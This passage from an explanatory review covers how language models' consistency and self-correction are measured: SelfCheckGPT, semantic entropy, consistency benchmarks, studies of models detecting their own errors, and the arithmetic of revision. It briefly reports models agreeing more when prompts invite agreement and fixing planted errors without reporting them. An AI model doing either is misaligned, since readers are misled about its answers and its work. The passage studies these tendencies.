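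- It answers differently when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, as with "Who wrote *Tom Sawyer*?" and "*Tom Sawyer* is a novel by which author?"
- It gives answers to different questions that can't both be true. For example, it says that a king opened a bridge in 1932, and later that the same king died in 1930.

If a model gives two answers that can't both be true, at least one is wrong. Contradictions are therefore an easy way to find errors without knowing anything about the subject. But a contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong, and both may be. Different answers also don't always contradict each other. For example, "Lyon" and "France" can both be correct answers to a question about someone's birthplace.

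A model's probabilities can also be inconsistent. Suppose a model gives 80% to "yes" when asked whether a claim is true, and 80% to "yes" when asked whether the same claim is false. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, so at least one of them is too high.

Agreement among a model's answers to repeated or reworded questions does not by itself show that the answers are correct. A program that answered "1912" to every question about a date would be perfectly consistent and nearly always wrong.

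### What agreement is worth

Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a certain question correctly, and probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on of giving each possible wrong answer. Someone asks it twice, in separate conversations. Then

P(right | the two answers agree) = p² ÷ (p² + q₁² + q₂² + …)

Suppose a model answers a question twice, independently, and each answer has a 30% chance of being right. If the wrong answers are spread evenly over ten alternatives, each alternative has a probability of 7%. Both answers are right 9% of the time, and both are the same wrong answer 10 × 0.07² = 4.9% of the time, so when the two answers agree, they are right about 65% of the time. If the model instead has a single wrong answer that it gives 70% of the time, both answers are wrong 49% of the time, and answers that agree are right only about 16% of the time.

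| | Errors spread over ten answers | Errors all the same |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that two answers agree | 14% | 58% |
| Chance that an answer is right if two agree | 65% | 16% |
| Chance that an answer is right if three agree | 89% | 7% |
| Chance that the first answer is right if two differ | 24% | 50% |

Agreement more than doubles the chance of being right for one model but roughly halves it for the model in the right-hand column, so for that model disagreement is the better sign. A third sample widens the gap. The right-hand model only ever gives two answers, so when they differ, one of them must be right, which explains the odd-looking last row.

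Comparing a model's answers to repeated or reworded questions exposes random guesses, such as invented birthdays, but misses settled misconceptions, such as a misquotation the model has seen thousands of times. A user can't tell from two matching answers which case applies, so someone has to measure how often matching answers are right, using questions with known answers. In the *Nature* experiment, withholding answers that didn't match removed about two-thirds of Gemini 3 Pro's errors, which suggests that most of its errors were closer to random guesses.

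The calculation also assumes that the model can't see its first answer when it gives the second. If it copied the first answer, the two would always agree but still be right only 30% of the time.

### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul and colleagues applied this idea to longer texts in *SelfCheckGPT* (2023). Their method needs no reference source and no access to the inside of the model:

1. Ask the model for a text, such as a short biography.
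2. Ask for it again several times, with enough randomness for the versions to differ.
3. Compare each sentence of the first text with each of the other versions. In one variant, a language model judges whether a given version supports the sentence.
4. Average the judgements. A sentence that few of the versions support is probably an invention.

If 18 of 20 versions call someone a physicist but only three give the same birthplace, the birthplace is suspect.

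*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) describes a variant that needs less computation and relies on word counts. Software calculates how surprising the words of the first text are, given the words in the other versions. This variant needed the most extra versions before its results stopped improving, while the one that used a language model as judge needed far fewer. With ChatGPT as the judge, scores for whole passages had a correlation of 0.78 with human ratings using 20 extra versions, and 0.76 using four.

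A sentence can contain both a correct profession and an invented birthplace, and a score for the whole sentence doesn't show which is wrong. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) therefore scores individual facts, which made the text significantly easier to correct than scoring whole sentences did.

### Semantic entropy

Short answers raise the problem of "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", which are different strings with the same meaning. Kuhn and colleagues (2023) dealt with it by measuring variation in meaning, or semantic entropy, and Farquhar and colleagues (2024) published a journal version of the method. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) divides the calculation into three steps:

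1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that neither could be true without the other. A language model usually makes this judgement.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, which is higher when the answers are spread more evenly over more groups.

In the simple version that *HalluScan* (2026) uses, pₖ is the share of the answers that fall in group k, and

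semantic entropy = −Σ pₖ × ln pₖ

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia ten times and answers "Canberra" four times, "The capital is Canberra" four times and "Sydney" twice. Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of 1.05. Grouping them by meaning leaves shares of 0.8 and 0.2, and the entropy falls to 0.50. Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten with different meanings would give 2.30. A product could print "I don't know" whenever the entropy is above a cut-off.

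Researchers calculate semantic entropy in different ways, so figures from different papers may not be comparable. *HalluScan* counts answers, whereas *OpenHalDet* (2026) weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it. *OpenHalDet* also uses a different model to judge entailment than some earlier work did. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) argues that these probabilities make the measure unreliable, because small changes to the model can alter them substantially.

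Semantic entropy also rises when answers differ without conflicting. "Born in Lyon" entails "born in France", but not the reverse, so the two answers go into separate groups. A model that varies how much detail it gives can therefore look unsure when it isn't.

Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as sampling one. *Semantic Entropy Probes* reduces the computation by training a probe to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal activity. The probe is trained on how much the model's answers vary, so nobody has to mark the answers as right or wrong.

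But a probe that predicts disagreement between answers misses the same errors as measuring disagreement directly: those the model repeats consistently. If a model gives the wrong answer "Sydney" ten times out of ten, its semantic entropy is 0, the best possible score. The answer "winger" for Gareth Bale was an error of this kind. *Semantic Energy* (2025) also attributes some failures of semantic entropy to the limits of entropy as a measure of uncertainty.

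*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) trains models to give more varied answers so that their uncertainty is easier to detect. This could help with a model that has several candidate answers but nearly always gives the most likely one. It is unlikely to help if the model learned only a single, wrong answer.

### How consistent current models are

The best models answer easy questions correctly almost every time, but they often fail on at least one repeat or variant. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people would find simple. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

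The prompts form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change the wording, the objects or the layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

The five best models got 96% to 98% of prompts right on a single try. They passed every family of prompt variants when succeeding at least once was enough, but an average of 85.8% of families when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and all the variants. By this stricter standard, GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4%, and the weakest model in the main comparison passed 18.6%.

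The strict measure seems to require 16 right answers per family, from four attempts at each of four prompts. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would pass only about 61% of families. The leading models did much better than that, so their errors must be concentrated in a few families. Repetition may not expose some of these errors, because a model that miscounts the mugs the same way every time appears confident in its answer.

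These results don't measure how often models fail on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also looked for failures that would surprise people. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the figures are less informative about factual questions in plain text. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text.

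Models are also inconsistent on harder visual tasks. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) describes a test in which each model attempts 161 tasks about scientific images three times each. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best result at launch, answering 103 tasks correctly all three times. The models solved similar numbers of tasks at least once, and the top scorers stood out mainly because they solved tasks more consistently.

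Both tests require correct answers. AA-Symmetry, which Artificial Analysis (2026) released in November, instead checks whether a model's answer stays the same, right or wrong. It turns 120 questions into 440 variations by reordering the options, swapping their labels or negating yes-or-no questions. The test is part of an index for decision models, which choose from a fixed list of options and give a probability for each. A company might use one to send a customer's complaint to the right department.

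A question scores 0 if the model's preferred option changes between variations. Otherwise, Artificial Analysis takes the probability p of that option in each variation and rescales it so that chance is 0 and certainty is 1. With K options, the rescaled value is

(p − 1/K) ÷ (1 − 1/K)

The score is 1 minus the gap between the highest and lowest of these values. If a model gives "yes" 90% in one version of a yes-or-no question and the equivalent answer 70% in another, the values are 0.8 and 0.4, and the question scores 0.6. A model therefore loses points when its confidence varies, even if its answer stays the same.

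At launch, Mammoth 27B kept the same answer across variations on 99% of questions, Drex Max v1.1 on 91%, GLiDE v1.2 on 88% and Clef on 67%. Artificial Analysis attributes Mammoth's lead to a high abstention rate, which makes the lead less impressive, since a program that answered "I don't know" to every question with complete confidence would score 100.

Artificial Analysis' *SubQ Snap 1.3 scores 77 on the Decision Index v2.1* (2026) gives SubQ Snap 1.3 the top score on the updated AA-Symmetry, 92, but describes it as consistent on only 69% of questions. Any change of answer scores 0, so the model must have kept its answer on at least 92% of questions to score 92. The 69% probably counts only the questions where its confidence also stayed the same.

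Chatbots have trouble with some of the same changes. *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency* tested several open and commercial language models by replacing words with synonyms or antonyms and by adding phrases that invite agreement. Many of the models answered "yes" more often when these phrases were added. They did especially badly with antonyms, which change the right answer from "yes" to "no", as when "Is the river long?" becomes "Is the river short?" Some of these tendencies seem to begin in pretraining, and post-training doesn't fully remove them.

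Rewording can expose errors that repetition misses. A model might say "yes" all ten times it is asked whether a river is long, and all ten times it is asked whether the same river is short. Semantic entropy would be 0 for each question, but the two answers contradict each other. Rewording reveals this error because it comes from the form of the question. If the model had learned the wrong length for the river, its answers could be wrong under every wording and still be consistent with each other.

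### Whether a model notices its own inconsistency

In all these tests, software asks the questions and compares the answers, so the model doesn't have to detect conflicts itself. It could do so only if both answers were in the text it was processing. Usually they aren't, because each run starts from its own prompt, without text from the other runs.

Even old models can make some use of their other answers when software puts those answers in the prompt. Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 check its own passages against four other versions it had written. Its scores had a correlation of 0.73 with human ratings, compared with 0.76 when ChatGPT did the checking. Kadavath and colleagues found that models were better at judging a proposed answer after seeing several of their own answers to the same question.

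This task is closer to reading comprehension than to self-knowledge. GPT-3 had to decide whether one text supported a sentence in another. Having written both texts gave it no evident advantage, since ChatGPT did slightly better. The software had also done the hardest part, which was to treat the passage as possibly wrong and collect other versions of it.

A model can also judge its own answer without seeing any alternatives, and its judgement sometimes contradicts the answer. For example, a model may answer that Sydney is the capital of Australia, then answer "no" when asked whether Sydney is the capital. When the two replies conflict, at least one is wrong, but it isn't always the original answer, because the wording of the second question can bias the reply.

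Suppose an author is right 60% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. An accepted answer is right about 63% of the time, only slightly above the original 60%. A rejected answer is wrong about 57% of the time, up from 40%. Rejection is the more useful signal, but this judge rejects only 14% of answers, and nearly half of those are right.

The models that Kumaran and colleagues tested were poor at giving quick verdicts on their own answers. An outside program extracted more information about those answers from the models' token probabilities than the models gave when asked. Checking an answer in depth by working through its steps is a different task.

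A language model predicts each new answer from the conversation so far, which favours answers that fit its earlier ones. If it invents a person's birth date in its first reply and a user then asks how old that person was in 1950, it can calculate an age that matches the invented date. Because the second answer depends on the first, their agreement is no evidence that either is correct.

The same difficulty affects a reasoning model that tries a question twice in one chain of thought, because its first attempt can influence its second. An agent that can start fresh copies of itself could avoid this by giving each copy only the question and comparing the replies, as outside software does in SelfCheckGPT.

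## Finding an error in one's own answer

Models sometimes reject their own answers when checking them, and they do so more often when the answers are wrong. This is unexpected because the same weights produce both the answer and the check. If a model gave the answer to which it assigned the highest probability, that answer should still rank highest when the model checks it.

### How a system can disagree with its own choice

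People also notice many of their mistakes without help, some of them almost at once. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, compared three explanations, using choices between two options, such as whether dots on a screen are moving left or right. In the first-order explanation, the same evidence determines both the choice and the confidence in it. Someone whose evidence makes "left" 60% likely answers "left" with 60% confidence. If p is the probability of "left", then

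confidence = the larger of p and 1 − p

In a first-order system, confidence in a choice between two options is never below 50%, because the person would then have chosen the other option. Such a system can therefore be unsure of its answer, but it can't conclude that the answer is probably wrong.

A "postdecisional" system can detect its own errors because it gets more evidence after choosing. Suppose a person judging whether dots are moving left or right answers "left" with 60% confidence, then catches another glimpse that is three times as likely if the dots are moving right. The odds on "left" fall from 1.5 to 0.5, a probability of 33%, so the person now thinks the answer was probably a mistake.

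In a second-order system, the choice and the confidence come from separate but related evidence. The system judges its own choice much as an observer would judge someone else's, by combining the observer's own view of the dots with the fact that a fairly reliable person said "left". The system catches the most errors when the evidence behind its confidence is accurate and not too closely tied to the evidence behind its choice. If the two are identical, the system is first-order and catches none.

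*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model answering a question to a person recalling a fact, and a model checking an answer to a person recognising one. A person who is asked for the capital of Australia may say "Sydney" and realise on hearing it that it's wrong. Similarly, a model has only the question when it produces an answer, but it can process the question and the complete answer together when it checks.

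In this comparison, token probabilities are the model's first-order confidence. The puzzle is a little weaker for open questions than for two-way choices, because the most likely of many answers may have a probability of only 30%. A system with only first-order confidence could then report that its answer was probably wrong, but it would have no better answer to give.

### Answering, checking and answering again

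Kumaran and colleagues tested Gemma 3 27B on 7,227 general-knowledge questions from a set called TriviaQA. They always took the likeliest next token, so a second answer couldn't differ from the first by chance. Each question had three stages:

1. The model gave a short answer without reasoning and chose one of ten phrases to describe its confidence.
2. A new prompt showed it the question and its answer, and it replied "Y" or "N" to say whether the answer was correct.
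3. It saw its verdict as well, and gave what it now took to be the correct answer.

Gemma confirmed 98% of its correct answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. About five in six of the answers it rejected were wrong. Its confirmations were much less informative, because the answers it confirmed were correct about 82% of the time, compared with 75.5% for all its answers.

Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had detected and 27% of those it had missed. In both groups, only about a third of the new answers were right. Overall accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

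That rise is weaker evidence of a second-order process than it seems. The first prompt forbade reasoning but the last one didn't, and the final answers often included reasoning, so part of the improvement may come from letting the model write more.

Gemma's verdict on its own answer can't be just a readout of the token probabilities that produced the answer. Token probabilities and verbal confidence were about equally good at predicting whether the first answer was right, with AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.74. But among wrong answers, token probabilities were no better than chance at predicting which ones Gemma would reject, while verbal confidence had an AUROC of about 0.7.

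The researchers then trained probes on the model's activity at the line break just after the answer in the second prompt. Because a model processes text in order, at that point it has processed the question and the answer but not the request to verify. Among wrong answers, the probes predicted which ones Gemma would reject with an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.715 for the best combination of outward measures, so the verdict was mostly settled before Gemma processed the request.

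The 0.958 figure measures how well the probe predicted Gemma's verdict on each answer, not how well it detected errors. Every answer in that comparison was wrong, and Gemma labeled about two-thirds of them correct. Software that relied on the probe's prediction of that verdict would therefore miss most of the errors that Gemma misses.

The probe also weakly predicted which errors Gemma could fix. Among the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, the probe predicted which new answers would be right with an AUROC of 0.614, while the outward measures did no better than chance. This suggests that the activity contains some information about whether a better answer is available.

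Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the activity at the line break influences the verdict. When they scrambled the model's representation of the answer, its verdicts barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original activity only at the line break recovered about 74% of that ability. But removing the activity at the line break from an otherwise normal run had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information.

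The main results also held for Qwen 2.5 7B on 3,500 questions. It detected about half its errors, and its accuracy rose from 58.5% to 63.2%. Gemma did worse on a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On the "neither" items, the only ones the researchers analysed in detail, it rejected about 45% of its correct answers. A probe could still predict Gemma's verdicts and whether its corrections would succeed, but each task needed its own probe. Probes trained on one task to predict which corrections would succeed were close to chance on the other.

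These results are evidence against a purely first-order explanation, at least for two fairly small models giving short answers. They don't show that the models are second-order systems in Fleming and Daw's sense. A postdecisional explanation may fit equally well, because a model might extract more from what it has learned when it processes its answer again.

### The same error under another name

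Gemma was much better at rejecting wrong answers that it hadn't produced. On 1,929 of the questions, it accepted 59% of its own errors but 31% of plausible wrong answers written by GPT-4o, 11% of obviously wrong ones and 2% of unrelated ones. One explanation is that a model's own error is the wrong answer it finds most plausible. Another is the wording of the prompt, which called the GPT-4o answers "the candidate's answer" instead of "your answer". The experiment changed both the answers and the wording, so it can't separate their effects.

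Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, kept the error the same and changed only where it appeared. In one version, a wrong statement, such as that 1 + 1 is 3, was already in the model's reply, and the model could continue from there. In the other, the same statement was in the user's message. Tsui measured how often the model still reached the right answer, and defined the "self-correction blind spot" as

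blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply, which cut the blind spot by 89.3%.

| Average accuracy | Trivial questions | School maths | Harder maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the model's reply | 50% | 18% | 20% |
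| Error in the user's message | 91% | 88% | 62% |
| Error in the model's reply, then "Wait" | 96% | 80% | 50% |

The 89.3% figure is the gap between the first two rows, not the number of failures. On the harder problems, the models still failed half the time after "Wait". Every item contained an error, so we can't tell from these results how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

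Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In several popular collections of example replies, the typical reply contains no words such as "Wait" or "However", which often introduce a correction. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical reply contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning a model on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot without this fine-tuning.

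Part of the effect may have a simpler cause, since a model usually stops after finishing an answer. Some of the models returned nothing at all when the error was in their own reply. A user message or the word "Wait" prompts the model to write more.

The blind spot also matters much less for errors that models make naturally. When Tsui moved errors that models had made and left uncorrected into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may lack the knowledge to recognise the rest, whoever seems to have made them. A planted error is easier to catch because it often conflicts with what the model would have written.

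A model may work around an error without mentioning it. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted false claims, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in models' reasoning and asked the models to audit it. They counted how often a model explicitly identified the claim as wrong. They then presented the same claim, word for word, labelled as a user message, a tool's output or an entry in the model's memory.

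The new labels raised the rate by 23 to 93 percentage points in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, each with 30 problems. Llama 3.3 70B never identified the false arithmetic claims in its own reasoning, but it identified 87% of them when they appeared as memories. Drawing attention to the claim doesn't seem to explain the increase, because the rate barely rose when the researchers repeated the claim inside Qwen 2.5 72B's own reasoning.

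But relabelling made little difference to the final answers. The models had often recalculated the right value without mentioning the wrong one, so much of their apparent failure to detect errors was a failure to report them. Unreported errors still matter to a reader who uses the intermediate figures. The effect is probably smaller in ordinary use, because Chen and colleagues kept only problems on which the model had failed to correct the claim unprompted.

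Labels don't fully explain why models that reason at length miss errors in their own answers. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) finds that models rate their own incorrect code too favourably, and that a larger reasoning budget doesn't consistently reduce the bias.

### Finding where a solution goes wrong

Detecting an error in a long solution means judging that something in it is wrong. Locating the error means finding the first wrong step, which is harder but more useful because the model can keep everything before that step.

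Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding errors and correcting them separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions written by PaLM 2, a Google model, and marked the first error, if any, in each. In one solution, the model was sorting four words alphabetically and left out "hypochlorite" at the fourth step. People without special training agreed almost perfectly about where such errors were. The best model, GPT-4, gave the right location, or correctly said there was no error, for only 52.9% of the solutions.

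Asking the model about each step separately found more errors but also produced more false alarms, since a model that checks 12 steps has 12 chances to mark a correct step as wrong.

Tyen and colleagues then told PaLM 2 where its first error was. The model rewrote that step, trying up to eight times to get something different, and continued from there. This fixed between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when the researchers chose the step at random. Knowing the location helps, but the paper's title overstates the benefit, since most of the wrong answers remained wrong.

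Telling a model the wrong location of an error may be worse than giving it no location. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) gave three models hints about where their errors were, and the hints made all three worse at correcting them. A model rather than a person produced the hints, so many of them may have been wrong. The strongest model also corrected the smallest share of its errors, 17%, perhaps because the errors that a strong model still makes are harder to see. But it made only 30 errors, so 17% is about five corrections.

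Reasoning models are much better at locating errors. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, gave Tyen and colleagues' test to several reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3. They compared o3's results with those GPT-4 got from a single prompt about the whole solution. For a fairer comparison, the middle column below gives GPT-4's best result from any of the three prompts in the 2023 study.

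| Task | GPT-4, one prompt | GPT-4, best prompt | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 35% | 44% | 64% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 62% | 91% | 92% |
| Logical deduction | 41% | 68% | 83% |
| Arithmetic | 44% | 44% | 91% |
| Matching brackets | 17% | 44% | 89% |

The improvement is large on arithmetic and brackets but almost disappears on swapped objects. But both models were looking for errors in short solutions by PaLM 2, so the test doesn't measure how well they find errors in their own answers.

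von Recum and colleagues came closer to that in a second experiment. They took correct solutions by nine open reasoning models and cut each one off at five different points. They then changed the reasoning, for example by inserting a faulty step or an invented mathematical fact, and let the model continue eight times. In most cases, the models still reached the right answer in at least five of the eight attempts. Larger models did better, and early changes did more damage than late ones.

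Short expressions of doubt, such as "let me check", seem important for recovery. When another model rewrote the reasoning in a different style without changing its content, such expressions became rarer and accuracy fell. Recovery can also make the reasoning much longer, by more than 200% after some of the changes.

These errors were also planted, in problems that every model had already solved. The results show that a reasoning model can recover from a false step that conflicts with what it has learned, but not that it can find an error caused by something it has learned incorrectly.

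*ReasoningFlow* (2026) examines how reasoning models check their own work. The models made an average of 19.1 checks of a recent step and 6.1 checks of a finished answer per solution. When a model corrected a recent step, the new version was more likely than the old one to be right and to contribute to a correct final answer. But earlier studies that the paper cites found that most checks of a finished answer restate it, whether or not it is right. "Let me double-check" at the end of a solution is therefore weak evidence that the answer has passed a real test.

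Training can make models better at checking their own answers. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), even small models became much more accurate at judging their own solutions after training on that task, and the skill extended to solutions by other models. The layout of a solution may matter too, as *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) argues.

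### Explaining an error afterwards

When a user points out an error, a model can usually give a fluent explanation of what went wrong. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, compared such explanations with the same models' performance in other conversations. Three people aged 17, 28 and 45 had written short answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" Six models had to match each answer to its author's age and gender. The task was designed to mislead, because the youngest author had written the most formal answer and the oldest had written about hockey tickets.

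In three versions of the task, Lee then revealed the correct matches and asked the model to explain its choices. The accuracy and confidence figures below come from the version with no added context, and the last column covers all three versions.

| Model | Correct matches | Average stated confidence | Explanations that mention stereotyping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
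| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping far more than any other model, often when criticising its own reasoning, yet it had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence. Guessing would have got a third of the matches right. Lee concludes that how well a model diagnoses its own reasoning doesn't indicate how good its judgement is.

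The mismatch depends mainly on DeepSeek V4. GPT-4o was almost as inaccurate but hardly ever mentioned stereotyping, and Claude Fable 5 rarely had an error to explain. Lee counted how often a word appeared and didn't rate the explanations. The study used only three texts. Each conversation started fresh, so DeepSeek couldn't have learned from its earlier explanations.

There is little reason to think that a good explanation of a mistake indicates good judgement. The model has already been shown the correct answer when it gives the explanation, and it can infer a plausible mistake by comparing that answer with its own. Lee suggests showing the model the three texts again in a new order after its explanation, but it could then copy the matches it had just seen. Different texts would better test whether the explanation had improved its judgement.

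## Revising an answer without new information

Gemma's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% when it revised its answers, but revising can also turn right answers into wrong ones. In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its answer without outside information, such as a search result, a test or a hint from a user. In the usual experiment, the model answers a question, reviews its answer in response to a second prompt, and then answers again.

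### The arithmetic of revision

Let a be the model's accuracy before revision, c the share of its wrong answers that it repairs, and b the share of its right answers that it spoils. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ab

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly. When it revises, it corrects 10% of its wrong answers and changes 3% of its right answers to wrong ones. The corrections add 2 percentage points to its accuracy and the new errors subtract 2.4, so accuracy falls by 0.4 points. Because the model starts with four right answers for every wrong one, it must correct wrong answers at four times the rate it spoils right ones to keep its accuracy the same.

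The required ratio rises steeply with accuracy, as Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out. At 95% accuracy, a model that spoils more than one in 19 of its right answers will lose accuracy even if it repairs every error. The same rates of repair and damage can therefore help a weak model and harm a strong one:

| Accuracy before revision | Ratio of c to b needed to break even | Change if c is 10% and b is 3% |
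|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | +3.5 points |
| 75% | 3 | +0.25 points |
| 80% | 4 | −0.4 points |
| 95% | 19 | −2.35 points |

Repeating the revision doesn't escape this problem. Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive a formula for accuracy after t rounds:

accuracy after t rounds = limit − αᵗ × (limit − starting accuracy)

If c and b stay the same in every round, the limit is c/(b + c) and α is 1 − b − c. With the rates in the table, the limit is about 77%, so a model that starts at 60% improves towards it and one that starts at 80% declines towards it. In practice, c probably falls from round to round because the model corrects its easiest errors first.

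A model can also abstain instead of replacing an answer it has flagged as doubtful. When Gemma replaced an answer it had correctly flagged as wrong, the new answer was right only about a third of the time. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, abstaining would have scored better.

### The dispute over early models

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a model write a reply, write feedback on it and rewrite it, up to four times. They reported that GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 improved by about 20 points on average across seven tasks. Several tasks, such as making a chatbot's reply more engaging, had no single right answer, and people or GPT-4 judged which version was better.

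On school maths, where answers are right or wrong, revision raised scores by between 0 and 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. The gains exceeded 5 points when an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, showed that other reported gains on reasoning tasks had depended on the same kind of help. Earlier experimenters had used the known answers to decide when to stop revising. The models therefore never revised a right answer, which made b zero by design. Huang and colleagues ran the tests with and without that help:

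| | Before revision | Revising only wrong answers | Two rounds without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, commonsense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, commonsense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The commonsense questions have five options, so a program that replaced each wrong answer with a random untried option, twice if necessary, would have raised GPT-3.5's accuracy to about 88%, only slightly below the 89.7%.

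Totals like these don't show how many answers a model corrected, but Reitich used them to work out the possible range for GPT-4, which got 191 of 200 maths problems right before revision and 183 after one round. Only nine answers were wrong at first, so GPT-4 corrected between zero and nine and changed between eight and 17 from right to wrong. With help, it got 195 right, so it corrected exactly four. If it also corrected four without help, it must have changed 12 from right to wrong.

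Huang and colleagues also objected to how researchers had measured success. Revision uses several replies, so they argued that a fair comparison would give the unrevised model as many attempts. When copies of GPT-3.5 criticised each other's maths solutions over nine replies, accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 88.2% for taking the most common of nine independent answers.

The other objection was that a vague first prompt can make revision look useful. One of the Self-Refine tasks was to write a sentence containing 20 to 30 given words. With clearer initial instructions, the score fell from 81.8 before revision to 75.1 after it.

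Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) replied in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* that the prompts for revision had been unfair too. Huang and colleagues had told some models to "find problems" with their answers, which suggests that there are problems. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that a snake in tall grass would be in a field. When told to find problems, it wrote that snakes also live in forests and changed its answer to "tropical forest". When asked to verify whether its answer was the most appropriate, it kept "field".

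They also set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. GPT-3.5 tended to give its verdict on an answer before its reasons, so a change in one randomly chosen word could reverse the verdict. GPT-4 usually reasoned first and was less sensitive to temperature.

With neutral prompts and zero temperature, average accuracy rose for all four main models, but only by 0.6 to 1.1 points. With the "find problems" prompts, GPT-4 lost 8.6 points. Two Qwen 2.5 models gained more, at 4.3 and 11.7 points. The 14-billion-parameter model had the larger gain of the two, but it had started well behind the 7-billion one, so something may have been wrong with its first answers.

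Some of the benefit also comes from more reasoning. When GPT-3.5 answered the commonsense questions without reasoning, then reasoned about its answer before judging it, its accuracy rose from 75.35% to 75.92%. It also scored 75.92% when it reasoned from the start and never revised.

Neutral wording and zero temperature don't guarantee a gain. Huang and colleagues had already tried a mild prompt at zero temperature, asking models to check whether their answers were correct. After two rounds, GPT-4 Turbo still lost half a point on both tests, and Llama 2 lost about 20 points on each. The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. A bad prompt can lower scores a lot, while a good one produced only small gains for most of these models.

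In a 2024 survey of the field, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues similarly found no reliable evidence that a model could correct its own best answers on general tasks through prompting alone. They found that revision worked with reliable outside feedback, after large-scale fine-tuning, or on a few unusually suitable tasks, such as those whose answers divide into parts the model can check separately. They identified feedback as the bottleneck, and criticized researchers for seldom comparing revision with strong alternatives, such as sampling several answers.

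### Results for newer models

Later experiments have given conflicting results on whether revision helps, even for the same model. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) introduces CorrectBench, a benchmark covering commonsense questions, maths and programming. The paper reports that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 improve consistently when they revise, though further rounds help less and less. But Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, found that a basic request to revise lowered DeepSeek-R1's average on five sets of puzzles and competition problems from 69% to 63%. OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 73% to 72%.

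Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (2026), treat repeated revision as a feedback loop in which the model is both the controller and the thing controlled. Their rule is to revise only if c/b is greater than a/(1 − a), the break-even condition above. They tested seven models on two sets of maths problems and one of general reasoning questions. Revision raised o3-mini's accuracy by 3.4 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 0.6, left o4-mini's unchanged, and lowered the accuracy of others, including GPT-5.

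The models that avoided a loss changed fewer than 0.5% of their right answers to wrong ones. When Liu and Meng gave GPT-4o mini a prompt that required it to verify its answer first, its rate of making this kind of change fell from 2% to zero, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. The prompt produced almost no net corrections, and Liu and Meng suggest that correcting more errors probably requires training.

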